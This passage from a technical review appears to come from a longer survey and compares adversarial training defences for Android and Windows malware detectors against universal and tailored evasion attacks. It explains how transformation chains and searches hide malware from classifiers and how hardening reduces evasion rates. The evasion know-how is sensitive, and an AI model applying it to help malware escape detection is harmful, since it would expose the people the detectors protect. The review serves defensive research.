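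$$\rho_{uni} \le \rho_{heap}^{(2s)} \le \rho_{heap}^{(s)} \le \rho_{adv}$$

Here $\rho_{heap}^{(s)}$ is the average loss when groups, or heaps, of $s$ images share a perturbation. All of these quantities are upper bounds on the universal risk, so training that reduces one of them also limits the damage a universal perturbation can do. Larger heaps give a tighter bound with essentially no extra computation, since the program computes the same gradients and averages them differently. A perturbation that works on a smaller heap is more likely to fail on other images.

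To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75% of images. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a change of 14.9 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255 was enough. Shared training with $s = 64$ raised this to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 when they accepted a drop in accuracy from 93.25% to 90%. Standard adversarial training came within about 5 of these values at the same accuracy, so it is already a fairly good defence against universal perturbations. The perturbation sizes are all upper bounds, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation that works.

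Shared training took 189 seconds per pass through the data, the same as standard adversarial training. Two earlier defences took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds and gave less protection. Both trained the network on a stock of universal perturbations that were not adjusted after each update to the network, and Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to the stock. A defender who computes one good universal perturbation and adds the resulting examples to the training set also risks overfitting.

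Shared training reduced robustness to tailored attacks. In an experiment on labelling street scenes, it nearly doubled the size of the universal perturbation an attacker needed compared with standard adversarial training (111.7 against 62.5), but roughly halved the size needed for a perturbation tailored to one input (5.9 against 11). Mummadi and colleagues explain that a tailored perturbation can erase edges already in an image, while a universal one can only add patterns, because the attacker does not know the image in advance. This explanation may not apply to Android malware, where even tailored attacks usually only add code.

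Later work on images has tried to avoid using universal perturbations in training. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that such perturbations let a few features dominate the activity in a network's deeper layers. They altered clean images to produce the same kind of dominance and fine-tuned the network to classify them correctly, using at most 5% of the training data. Across seven networks, the average success rate of universal attacks fell from 79% to 3%, clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, and the method took 19 minutes on average. All seven networks were image classifiers, and the method relies on hidden layers, which linear detectors and decision trees do not have.

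### Training on transformed malware

The image methods do not transfer directly to malware, because they follow gradients and limit the attacker by the size of the perturbation, not by the toolkit. Labaca-Castro and colleagues therefore keep the min-max structure but replace the perturbation $\delta$ with a chain of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ drawn from the toolkit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\mathbf{T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\left[L(\theta, \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)), y)\right]$$

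Training applies the chain of transformations only to malware, because attackers have no reason to disguise harmless programs. The transformed program's feature vector, $\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))$, includes any side effects of the transformations, so the detector trains on changes that an attacker with this toolkit can make.

Their procedure for Android begins with ordinary training. In each of the last $N$ epochs, where an epoch is one full pass through the training data, the program carries out these steps:

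1. Take the next minibatch and find the malware in it that the partly trained detector already catches.
2. Search the toolkit for the chain that lets the largest share of this malware evade detection. This is the same greedy search as in the attack itself.
3. Apply the chain to the malware in the minibatch, either to all of it or to half, and keep the label "malware".
4. Update the detector's parameters on the minibatch, which also contains the unmodified harmless apps.
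5. Move on to the next minibatch and search again, this time against the updated detector.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues tried $N$ = 1, 3 and 5. They then attacked each finished detector with a new search, because a chain that worked on the undefended detector is a poor test of the hardened one.

This resembles shared adversarial training, with all the malware in each minibatch forming a single heap. The new search in step 5 also addresses the problem with precomputed perturbations, because once the detector has learned to resist one chain, the search will find another. The loss doesn't need a cap, since the search counts how many samples evade detection, regardless of the margin.

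Choosing a chain for each minibatch has the same weakness as using small heaps. Only about 10% of the apps in the DREBIN20 dataset are malicious, so a minibatch of 128 would contain about 13 malicious apps, and a chain that hides all 13 may not be the best one for malware in general. However, the detector trains on many different chains over many minibatches, which may help.

In step 3, the program modifies either all the malware in the minibatch (the "pure" setting) or half of it, leaving the rest unchanged (the "mixed" setting).

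The pure setting gives the detector the most practice with disguised malware, but it no longer sees any ordinary malware and may lose the ability to recognise it. Most malware that a detector meets in use may well be unmodified, so this could be a serious loss. The mixed setting guards against it. It also resembles the approach of Mummadi and colleagues, who minimise a weighted sum of the adversarial risk and the expected risk,

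$$\sigma \rho_{adv} + (1-\sigma)\rho_{exp}$$

The pure setting corresponds to $\sigma = 1$ for the malware and the mixed setting to $\sigma = 0.5$, though 0.5 is not necessarily the right proportion in every case. Bostani and colleagues varied the share of modified samples in their Android experiments and concluded that this share controls the balance between robustness and clean performance.

In their experiments, training on realistic modifications, meaning ones that a working app can have, helped preserve clean performance. It improved robustness only under some conditions, which depended on the classifier and the features. So the argument that feature-space training wastes effort on impossible programs holds for clean performance but is less certain for robustness.

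### Synthetic samples for decision trees

EMBER's classifier needs a different procedure because its decision trees do not train on minibatches over several epochs, which steps 1 to 5 require. Modifying Windows executables also takes much more work than modifying Android apps. Labaca-Castro and colleagues therefore modify a limited number of real files and use them to estimate how the toolkit changes feature vectors in general.

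They run the universal attack on a set of malicious files and compare the feature vectors before and after. For each feature, they calculate the share of files in which it changed and use this as the probability that the attack changes it. During training, they generate as many synthetic samples as they need by taking a malicious file's vector and changing each feature with its estimated probability, keeping the label "malware". The pure and mixed settings work as before.

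The sampler treats each feature separately, as if changes to one had nothing to do with changes to another. Suppose feature A changes in 80% of the modified files and feature B changes in 50%, but B never changes unless A does. Independent sampling gets both of these percentages right and the combinations wrong:

| Combination | Real modified files | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both change | 50% | 40% |
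| Only A changes | 30% | 40% |
| Only B changes | 0% | 10% |
| Neither changes | 20% | 10% |

In 10% of the synthetic samples, B changes without A, a combination the toolkit cannot produce. The trees may use some of their limited number of branches to recognise it. The synthetic data also has too few samples in which both features change, which is the most common real combination.

With ten separate pairs like this one, only about 35% of the synthetic samples ($0.9^{10}$) would be free of impossible combinations. A single transformation in the Windows toolkit changes 27.7% of EMBER's features on average, or more than 600 of them, and many of these changes must be connected. For example, adding a section to a file affects both the section features and the file size.

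Labaca-Castro and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is probably false in places, but defend it on the grounds that the hardened classifier resists a new attack. The assumption may do little harm if the features that most affect the trees' predictions change in nearly every modified file, because the sampler will then usually change them together anyway.

The sampler also departs from the universal objective in two ways. First, each synthetic sample gets its own random perturbation, so the trees do not train against a shared one. Second, the probabilities come from an attack on the undefended classifier and do not change during training. This makes the method closer to what Bostani and colleagues call adversarial retraining. It also creates the risk that Mummadi and colleagues described, of overfitting to a fixed set of perturbations.

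Decision trees can also be trained against attacks that are updated as the model is built. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) does this with "adversarial boosting". Boosting adds trees in rounds, and in each round the method attacks the trees built so far and adds the successful evasions to the training data for the next tree. It generated more than 11 million evasive samples. On a handwritten-digit recognition task, the hardened trees were much harder to evade and no less accurate.

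Kantchelian and colleagues changed feature values directly and tailored each change to its sample. A version of their method for malware could search for the best chain of transformations in every round, but the defender would have to modify real executables each time, which the sampler avoids.

For a neural network on EMBER's features, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) describes a training variant that follows gradients but changes only a selected subset of the features. This is another way to keep training close to what an attacker can do. Unlike the sampler, it adapts to the network during training, but neither method captures which features change together.

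### Why linear detectors adapt poorly

The toy linear detector flags any program that scores above 0. The attacker hid two of three malware samples by adding features with weights of -1.5 and -1.0. Suppose adversarial training on the modified samples changes these weights to -0.3 and -0.2. Adding both features now lowers a score by only 0.5, so the samples that originally scored 1, 2 and 4 score 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the detector flags all three.

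The original negative weights also helped the detector recognize harmless apps. Suppose a harmless app contains both features and used to score -1.0. The two features contributed -2.5 to that score and now contribute only -0.5, so the app scores +1.0 and the detector flags it. A linear detector gives a feature the same weight in every program, so it cannot discount the feature in malware without also discounting it in harmless apps. The defender could raise the threshold to clear the harmless app, but then some malware would pass as well.

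The attacker can also add other features. The toy detector had two more with weights of -0.8 each, which training did not change. Adding all four features lowers a score by 2.1. The first two samples' scores drop to -1.1 and -0.1, so two of the three samples evade detection again, as they did before training.

Training the detector to discount the new pair in the next minibatch may undo what it learned earlier. The malware in that minibatch carries the new features but not the old ones, which still appear in harmless apps. The update therefore tends to make the old features' weights more negative, so the detector again treats those features as typical of harmless apps. Labaca-Castro and colleagues predicted that their linear detector would "forget" earlier perturbations for this kind of reason, and in their tests it gained much less than the neural network against long chains. Bostani and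 colleagues likewise attribute the forgetting to the limited capacity of linear classifiers.

A neural network can make the effect of one feature depend on others. In the toy example, it could learn to count the first two features as signs of a harmless app only if the app has none of the usual signs of malware. The harmless app would then keep its score of -1.0, and the three malware samples would keep their scores of 1, 2 and 4 whatever the attacker added. This solution works well against the Android toolkit because the toolkit cannot remove anything, so the signs of malware remain in the disguised app. A harmless app that has some of those signs, such as a messaging app that needs permission to send texts, would still be more likely to cause a false alarm.

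## How much protection the training gave on Android and Windows

On Android, adversarial training cut the universal evasion rate (UER) of an attack on a neural network from 99.5% to about 20%. It helped the linear detector far less, and the same attack still hid more than 80% of the malware that detector had caught. On Windows, the training stopped the attack almost completely, but the detector then missed ordinary malware noticeably more often.

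Labaca-Castro and colleagues got these results by attacking each detector again after hardening it. The attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker searched again for the best transformation chain against the hardened detector. On Android the attacker knew everything about that detector, while on Windows the attacker had limited knowledge but could see its confidence scores. In both cases the attacker could use only the toolkit the defender had trained against, which was 1,395 pieces of code on Android and ten transformations on Windows.

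### Android

The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) on unmodified malware at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and the UER for chains of up to one, four and ten transformations. $N$ is the number of final epochs in which the detector trained on transformed apps. For comparison, Labaca-Castro and colleagues also trained networks in feature space, changing up to 20 or 40 features per vector whether or not a working app could produce the result. All the training malware had such changes in the "pure" versions, and half of it did in the "mixed" versions.

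| Detector | TPR, unmodified malware | UER, 1 step | UER, 4 steps | UER, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, undefended | 85.5% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear, $N$ = 1 | 77.5% | 23.0% | 70.4% | 95.7% |
| Linear, $N$ = 3 | 76.6% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 87.0% |
| Linear, $N$ = 5 | 76.1% | 17.4% | 35.1% | 82.6% |
| Network, undefended | 90.0% | 78.8% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Network, $N$ = 1 | 87.4% | 5.3% | 17.9% | 53.5% |
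| Network, $N$ = 3 | 87.1% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 19.7% |
| Network, $N$ = 5 | 87.2% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| Network, feature space, 20 changes, mixed | 87.2% | 46.9% | 75.3% | 89.2% |
| Network, feature space, 20 changes, pure | 84.3% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| Network, feature space, 40 changes, mixed | 87.7% | 18.4% | 38.0% | 66.6% |
| Network, feature space, 40 changes, pure | 34.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

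Out of 1,000 malicious apps, the undefended network would catch 900 unmodified, but only about 5 after an attack with ten transformations. The network hardened with $N$ = 3 would catch 871 unmodified and about 700 after the attack. This calculation assumes that the TPR and the UER refer to the same threshold, which the paper does not state, and that the transformations never cause the detector to catch an app it had missed.

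The hardened network also caught slightly more unmodified malware than the undefended linear detector (87.1% against 85.5%). A defender still using DREBIN's original linear classifier could therefore improve on both measures by switching to the hardened network.

Hardening lowered the linear detector's TPR at $N$ = 5 by 9.4 percentage points, about three times the network's loss. The UER for a single transformation fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, but most of this improvement disappeared against longer chains. Of 1,000 malicious apps, the hardened linear detector would catch 761 in their original form but only about 130 after ten transformations. This fits the prediction that a linear detector loses resistance to earlier perturbations as it is trained on new ones.

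This loss barely shows in the AUC-ROC, which fell only from 0.981 to 0.978 for the linear detector and from 0.992 to 0.990 for the network. The loss is concentrated at low FPRs, which contribute little to the AUC-ROC.

For the network, training on transformed apps for three epochs worked much better than for one, but five epochs brought no further gain. Its UER at ten transformations was slightly higher with five epochs than with three, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Labaca-Castro and colleagues take the close results as a sign that the robustness was near its limit. The linear detector still improved between three and five epochs, with its UER falling from 47.0% to 35.1% at four transformations and from 87.0% to 82.6% at ten. The paper gives one figure per detector and does not report how much the figures vary between training runs, so small differences in the table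 mean little. The fall from 99.5% to about 20% is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

### Comparison with feature-space training

Feature-space training with 40 changes in the mixed setting preserved clean performance slightly better than training on transformed apps, with a TPR of 87.7%. But its UER at ten transformations was 66.6%, more than three times the rate for training on transformed apps. Feature-space training with 20 changes gave little protection against long chains of transformations in either setting.

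The network trained with 40 changes in the pure setting has the lowest UER in the table, 3.6%. This is misleading because the UER covers only malware that the detector catches in its original form, and this network caught just 34.7% of the original malware. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, it would catch 347 in their original form and about 335 when disguised, less than half as many as the network hardened on transformed apps.

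Labaca-Castro and colleagues attribute the difference to the realism of their training samples. The comparison is consistent with this, but the two kinds of training also differed in the size of the modifications, which could explain the difference as well. The most effective single transformations changed 18.5 features on average, so a chain of four can change more than 40 and a chain of ten many more. The feature-space networks may therefore have faced larger modifications than any they had trained on. Their results also fit this explanation. With 40 changes in the mixed setting, the UER was 18.4% for one transformation and rose steeply as the chain grew.

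A feature-space network trained with 100 or 200 changes would have helped separate the two explanations, but Labaca-Castro and colleagues tried only 20 and 40. The attack also favoured their own method, because it used the same pieces of code that the method had used to train the detector. Bostani and colleagues' mixed results on realistic training are another reason not to attribute the whole difference to realism.

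### How thorough the Android attack was

The UER of about 20% comes from one search with ten transformations, and an attacker with the same toolkit might do better. Against the network hardened with $N$ = 3, the UER rose from 1.6% with one transformation to 7.7% with four and 19.7% with ten, so it was still rising when the search stopped. Labaca-Castro and colleagues chose the limit of ten because it was ample for the undefended detector, and they did not report longer chains against the hardened one. Longer chains would make an app larger and more conspicuous, but adding code breaks Android apps much less often than it breaks Windows files.

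The search method may also have been poorly suited to the hardened network. At each step it kept the transformation that let the most malicious apps evade detection. That works well when one insertion hides most of the malware, but against the hardened network even the best first choice hid only 1.6%. A transformation that brought every app close to the threshold without pushing any across would have scored zero, even though it might have been the best start to a long chain of transformations. A search guided by confidence scores, like the one used on Windows, could show whether the hardened network is as strong as it looks.

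A greedy search also tests very few combinations. The 1,395 pieces of code can form more than $10^{24}$ sets of ten, but the search tries fewer than 14,000 chains. It never replaces an early choice that combines badly with later ones. These limits didn't matter against the undefended linear detector, where nearly any good choice was enough, but they could matter against a network that has learned to score features in combination.

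Because of these limits, the reported UER is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the toolkit. The toolkit is also fixed, and Labaca-Castro and colleagues say they cannot guarantee robustness against transformations outside it.

### Windows

The defender trained EMBER's decision trees on synthetic samples that imitate the toolkit's effect on feature vectors. The pure setting reduced the detector's AUC-ROC to 0.624, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so Labaca-Castro and colleagues continued only with the mixed setting, which they tested at two thresholds.

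| Detector | Threshold | TPR, unmodified malware | UER, 1 step | UER, 4 steps | UER, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.90 | 92.1% | 4.0% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| Hardened, mixed | 0.90 | 83.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Undefended | 0.87 | 93.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| Hardened, mixed | 0.87 | 85.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the UER for four transformations fell from 34.1% to 0.1%, or about one file in the test set. The TPR fell by 8.5 percentage points, nearly three times the Android network's loss. Labaca-Castro and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which cannot adjust the transformation chains as the trees learn.

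Protection was weaker at the 0.87 threshold. A single transformation hid 2.6% of the files both before and after hardening, and longer chains hid fewer than that after hardening. An attacker can use whichever chain works best, so the fair comparison is between the best chain before hardening, which hid 20.3% of the files, and the best one after, which hid 2.6%, still a reduction of almost nine tenths.

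Because the synthetic samples stayed fixed during training, the trees might have learned to resist only the old chains. The new search found different chains, without the transformation that had contributed most to evasion before, but they also failed, probably because the chains in this toolkit change similar features. When Labaca-Castro and colleagues compared six of them on the undefended detector, the features that changed most were nearly the same for all six, and longer chains did not change many more features than a single transformation. A detector that learns to recognise those changes can resist chains that were not used in its training.

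The hardened trees may even treat the marks as evidence of malware. They caught at least 97% of the disguised files but only about 84% to 85% of unmodified malware, though these figures come from different sets of files and are not strictly comparable. The failure of the pure setting also suggests this explanation, because a detector trained only on disguised malware could hardly tell unmodified malware from harmless programs. If the explanation is right, an attacker restricted to this toolkit would evade detection more often by leaving a file unmodified. Harmless programs with similar marks, such as legitimately compressed ones, might also cause more false alarms.

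The paper's thresholds of 0.90 and 0.87 are fixed scores, and it reports that 0.87 corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%. But retraining can shift the scores of harmless programs, and the paper does not give a separate FPR for the hardened detector at either threshold. The training could therefore have harmed the detector's performance more or less than the fall in TPR suggests.

Several other figures in the Windows results do not fit together:

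- The text gives 0.853 for the mixed setting directly after an AUC-ROC of 0.624, as though it were also an AUC-ROC. The table lists it as the TPR at 0.87, which is more plausible because the table has a separate column for AUC-ROC.
- The hardened detector has an AUC-ROC of 0.988 at one threshold and 0.998 at the other. This measure covers all thresholds at once, so one detector can have only one value.
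- Lowering the threshold makes a detector flag more files, yet the hardened detector missed more disguised files at 0.87 than at 0.90. The two rows may describe separately trained detectors, or one may contain an error.
- A UER of 0.01% would be one file in 10,000, and the test set had about 1,000.
- The description of the undefended detector gives a TPR of 92.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. The results table pairs 92.1% with the threshold of 0.90, and gives 93.0% for the threshold that corresponds to that FPR.

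None of these discrepancies would overturn the finding that the attack became much less effective, but they make the exact Windows figures less trustworthy than the Android ones, especially the near-zero UER at 0.90. The Windows attack was also much weaker before the training, so there was less evasion to prevent.

### Perturbations that happened to recur

In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) tested reused perturbations against a wider range of defences. StratDef keeps several detectors, some of them adversarially trained, and picks one at random, with preset probabilities, to examine each file. This is a moving-target defence, because an attacker cannot be sure which detector will examine a file.

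The researchers ran eleven existing attacks against four substitute detectors and undid any change that would not be possible in a real program. This produced 4,608 evasive feature vectors from the DREBIN data and 5,640 from SLEIPNIR, the Windows dataset based on system functions. Rather than search for universal perturbations directly, they treated a set of changes as universal if it recurred exactly across several malware samples. About a third of the DREBIN vectors (1,541) and two fifths of the SLEIPNIR vectors (2,217) qualified.

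Accuracy stayed largely above 90% for most defences, including every version of StratDef. Undefended and weakly defended neural networks and support vector machines fell below about 40%. Some of the other defences with high accuracy were single detectors with a high level of ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that a defender can gain some protection against reused perturbations without training on them specifically.

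Rashid and Such measured accuracy on a mixture of programs, not the UER. They varied the share of evasive samples from none to all, and filled the rest with equal numbers of harmless programs and unmodified malware. When only a tenth of the samples are evasive, a detector that misses all of them can still score 90%, so high accuracy is evidence of protection only when the evasive share is large.

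A year later, the same researchers measured evasion directly in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They tested four moving-target defences, two systems in which several detectors vote, and one adversarially trained network. They started with about 230 malware samples per dataset and again kept only perturbations that had recurred exactly.

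| Dataset | Average evasion rate | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android, 2010–2012) | 20% | 77% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 4.7% | 21% |
| AndroZoo (Android, 2017–2018) | 3.3% | 14.1% |

The averages hide large differences between defences. Two of the moving-target systems, DeepMTD and MTDeep, were the easiest to evade, and further tests showed that their predictions hardly varied in practice. MTDeep's procedure for choosing among detectors had come to select only one.

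Neither study shows how well these defences would work against a perturbation optimised for reuse. A set of changes that worked on three samples out of 230 could count as universal, even though its UER would be only about 1%. Small sets of changes are more likely to recur exactly than large ones, so selecting perturbations that recurred probably favoured weak ones. In *StratDef*, the best version was only 52.6% accurate on DREBIN when all the samples came from the strongest attacker, who was not limited to recurring perturbations.

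The attacker had the defender's training data but computed the perturbations on substitute detectors, and did not adapt them to the defence either. The attacks changed only feature vectors, under rules that excluded impossible changes, so they did not require building a working program. The low evasion rates are therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than a low UER under a fresh search would be.

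### The age of the data

The three papers date from 2021 to 2023, but their data are older. Labaca-Castro and colleagues used Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and trained their Windows detector mostly on files from 2017. Because they split the Android data at random, the hardened Android detectors were never tested on malware from a later period than their training data. It is unknown how quickly the protection fades as malware changes.

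The labelling also makes detection easier than it is in practice. For Android, the dataset counts an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it and as harmless if none do. It leaves out apps with one to three detections, which are the most ambiguous. Labaca-Castro and colleagues note that any bias from such exclusions would favour the detectors.

Better Windows data now exist. *EMBER2024* covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and includes a separate challenge set of evasive malware and 14 trained classifiers for comparison. A limited search of research preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no repeat of the universal-perturbation tests on this or other recent data, though it could have missed one.

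Repeating the experiment with a current detector might give quite different numbers. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, from May 2026, describes the 2018 EMBER classifier as significantly easier to evade than modern detectors. None of the evasion tools tested appeared able to beat the more advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. However, the tools did not have to find one perturbation that worked on many files, and the researchers did not check that the modified files still ran. If a current detector also resists universal attacks better from the start, adversarial training would prevent less evasion than it did in 2021, but might reduce TPR just as much.

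Recent work tries to harden detectors that defenders update as malware changes. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) takes a detector already adapted to newer malware and trains it further on adversarial examples, partly to test whether robustness learned on older data carries over to newer data. The paper calls its framework "universal" because the same training procedure works with different attacks, not because many samples share a perturbation.

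## Whether the protection extends to attacks not seen in training

Labaca-Castro and colleagues attacked each hardened detector with the toolkit they had used to train it. A real attacker may have different tools, and the defender usually doesn't know which ones. Researchers disagree about how best to train a detector against unknown tools.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues favour training on modifications that leave a program working, so that the defender doesn't spend effort on weaknesses attackers can't exploit. Bostani and colleagues, in a November 2025 revision of their paper, found that the benefit depends on the features, the classifier and the attack. One neural network they trained on realistic modifications gained almost no protection against a second realistic attack. Another, trained on unrealistic modifications, gained some protection against both attacks.

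### Training on one Android attack and facing another

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, varying one part of adversarial training at a time. They used three kinds of classifier (a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network) and two ways of representing an app. The first, DREBIN, was cut down to its 10,000 most distinctive features, and its vectors are sparse because an app contains few of the possible strings. The second, RAMDA, has 379 features and dense vectors.

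They trained detectors on four attacks:

- PGD and JSMA follow the classifier's gradients and change the feature vector directly, so no working app may match the result. PGD's modified samples usually fool the classifier with more confidence than JSMA's.
- PK-Greedy is the input-specific attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which Labaca-Castro and colleagues adapted to make their universal attack.
- EvadeDroid also modifies real apps, but it sees only the detector's decisions.

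Bostani and colleagues then attacked the trained detectors with the two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, using 1,000 malicious apps that the detectors had caught before the apps were modified. The limit on the number of changed features was the same in training and in the attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of modified malware that a detector still catches. Some detectors resist an attack fairly well before any hardening, so Bostani and colleagues subtract the robust accuracy of the undefended detector, $R_v$, from that of the hardened one, $R_h$. To compare different settings, they divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

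$$R_{AT} = R_h - R_v, \qquad R_{rel} = \frac{R_{AT}}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

Suppose training raises one detector's robust accuracy from 0% to 40% and another's from 60% to 80%. The first gains more (40 points against 20), but the second has the higher relative robustness (50% against 40%) because training closed half of its gap to 100%. The measure is less informative when $R_v$ is close to 100, since an improvement from 98% to 99% also counts as 50%.

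The table gives the neural network's results, which Bostani and colleagues label as robust accuracy gained from training. A value of 0.3 therefore means that training added almost nothing, not necessarily that the detector missed 99.7% of the samples.

| Features | Limit on changes | Training attack | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
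| DREBIN | 50 | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| DREBIN | 50 | PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| DREBIN | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| DREBIN | 80 | JSMA | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| DREBIN | 80 | PGD | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| RAMDA | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | 90 | JSMA | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| RAMDA | 90 | PGD | 45.7 | 57.6 |
| RAMDA | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| RAMDA | 50 | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA | 50 | PGD | 47.4 | 59.4 |

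On DREBIN's features, training the network on one of the two realistic attacks did not protect it against the other. Training on EvadeDroid gave little protection even against EvadeDroid itself. Training on JSMA, whose modified samples may not correspond to any possible app, gave the best protection overall.

On RAMDA's features, the network that trained on EvadeDroid resisted both attacks far better than the networks that trained on JSMA or PGD. One likely reason is that RAMDA has fewer features than DREBIN, so two attacks are more likely to change the same ones. With a limit of 50 changes, an attack can alter 0.5% of the 10,000 DREBIN features but 13% of RAMDA's 379.

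The results also depended on the type of classifier. On DREBIN's features, training the linear detector on PGD gained 46 to 53 points, while training it on any of the other three attacks gained no more than 10. Training on PGD also greatly reduced clean performance, so Bostani and colleagues advise against using unrealistic samples to train linear models. The decision tree's results were erratic. In one series on RAMDA's features, its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was 58.1% when training allowed 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60.

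Swings like this make any single figure less reliable. Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed in large studies instead of averaging over repeated runs. Fixing the seed makes an experiment reproducible but does not show how much the result depends on the seed. The difference between 63.6 and 59.3 may therefore mean little, though the one between 0.3 and 48.4 is much harder to dismiss.

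To explain when protection carries over, the researchers counted how often training changed each feature and how often the attack did. Protection was better when training and the attack often changed the same features. They show this overlap only for RAMDA's features, so it does not directly explain why JSMA did so well on DREBIN's. They also measured how rough the boundary between the classes was, but this did not reliably predict robustness.

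### Why the two studies can both be right

Labaca-Castro and colleagues tested whether a detector resists a universal perturbation built from the toolkit it trained on. Bostani and colleagues tested whether a detector resists input-specific attacks, including attacks from another toolkit. In their closest equivalent to the first experiment, the DREBIN network trained on PK-Greedy gained 63.6 points against that same attack. Protection disappeared only when the toolkit changed, which Labaca-Castro and colleagues did not test.

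Universal attacks are easier to resist than tailored ones because the attacker has less freedom. A detector could therefore resist every universal chain from a toolkit and still miss malware that an attacker modified individually with the same tools.

The studies seem to disagree about how much realism helps against a familiar attack. In Labaca-Castro and colleagues' experiments, feature-space training gave much less protection than training on transformed apps. In Bostani and colleagues' comparison on DREBIN's features, training on the realistic attack beat training on PGD by 31 points, but beat training on JSMA by only 4. This may be partly because Bostani and colleagues allowed the same number of changes in training and in the attack, while Labaca-Castro and colleagues' feature-space networks could face larger changes than they had trained on.

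However, raising the limit on changes during training does not reliably solve this. Bostani and colleagues also trained DREBIN detectors on PGD samples with 100 to 800 changes, and the larger limits mostly made no difference or reduced robustness. PGD was the less effective of the two unrealistic attacks for training the network, so larger modifications of another kind might still help.

Neither study tested a universal perturbation built with an unfamiliar toolkit, which is what a malware service with its own tools would use. The hardened Android detectors of Labaca-Castro and colleagues used DREBIN's sparse features, the feature set on which protection carried over worst between the two realistic attacks. But the service's task would be harder than EvadeDroid's, because one perturbation has to work on many samples. The hardened network's resistance to such an attack could be anywhere between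 these two results. Testing it would require only a second collection of code to insert.

### Evidence from Windows detectors

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether unrealistic samples, which take little computation to generate, could replace realistic ones in training. They compared training on equal numbers of each in three applications: classifying text, detecting the network traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and detecting Windows malware.

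The unrealistic samples worked well for botnets but brought little or no benefit for malware, even when the researchers generated more of them. In the Android results, by contrast, JSMA gave substantial protection, and a larger share of modified samples in training often made neural networks more robust.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their results by comparing where the attacks move samples in feature space. They measure whether two attacks move a sample in the same direction, and how far each attack moves it. They call the second measure aggressiveness:

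$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two vectors, $x$ is the original sample, and $\hat{x}$ is its modified version. The vector $x^{nn}$ is the original sample nearest to $x$ that the detector correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. If the nearest harmless program is 10 units away and the attack moves the malware by 2, the aggressiveness is 0.2.

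In the malware experiment, the unrealistic samples moved much less far than the realistic ones and in different directions, so the detector was trained on small changes in the wrong places. This is similar to Bostani and colleagues' explanation for Android, where training helped most when it changed the same features as the attack. Unrealistic training attacks can change those features by chance, and realistic ones can miss them if they use the wrong toolkit.

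Like the comparison by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, this one also gave realistic training an advantage by testing the detector against the attack it had trained on. AIMED was the only realistic malware attack used. The experiment shows that unrealistic samples are a poor substitute for AIMED samples in defending against AIMED, but it does not test how well training on AIMED works against other attacks.

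In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) tested attacks not seen in training. They trained neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, using three attacks that keep the program working. Disp moves code within the file, IPR rewrites instructions in place, and the third, by Kreuk and colleagues, adds bytes outside the executable code. The simulated attackers knew everything about the network and modified 100 malicious files individually. Lucas and colleagues repeated the attacks five times and set each network's detection threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

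The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The row for training on Disp averages results from four versions of the network that differed in how much effort went into each training sample.

| Network | Disp | IPR | Kreuk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Trained on Disp only | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| Trained only on the attack it faced | 9% | 7% | 30% |
| Trained on all three | 14% | 13% | 21% |

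The best network against Disp reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Training on Disp also helped against the two other attacks, IPR and Kreuk, though Kreuk still succeeded about two thirds of the time. Lucas and colleagues attribute the protection against IPR to the similar ways IPR and Disp manipulate code.

Lucas and colleagues also trained on unrealistic samples, which they made by changing the most influential bytes in each file without regard to whether the program would still run. This training reduced the success of all three attacks, but it also lowered the true positive rate on unmodified malware from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training on any one of the real attacks caused at the setting they recommend.

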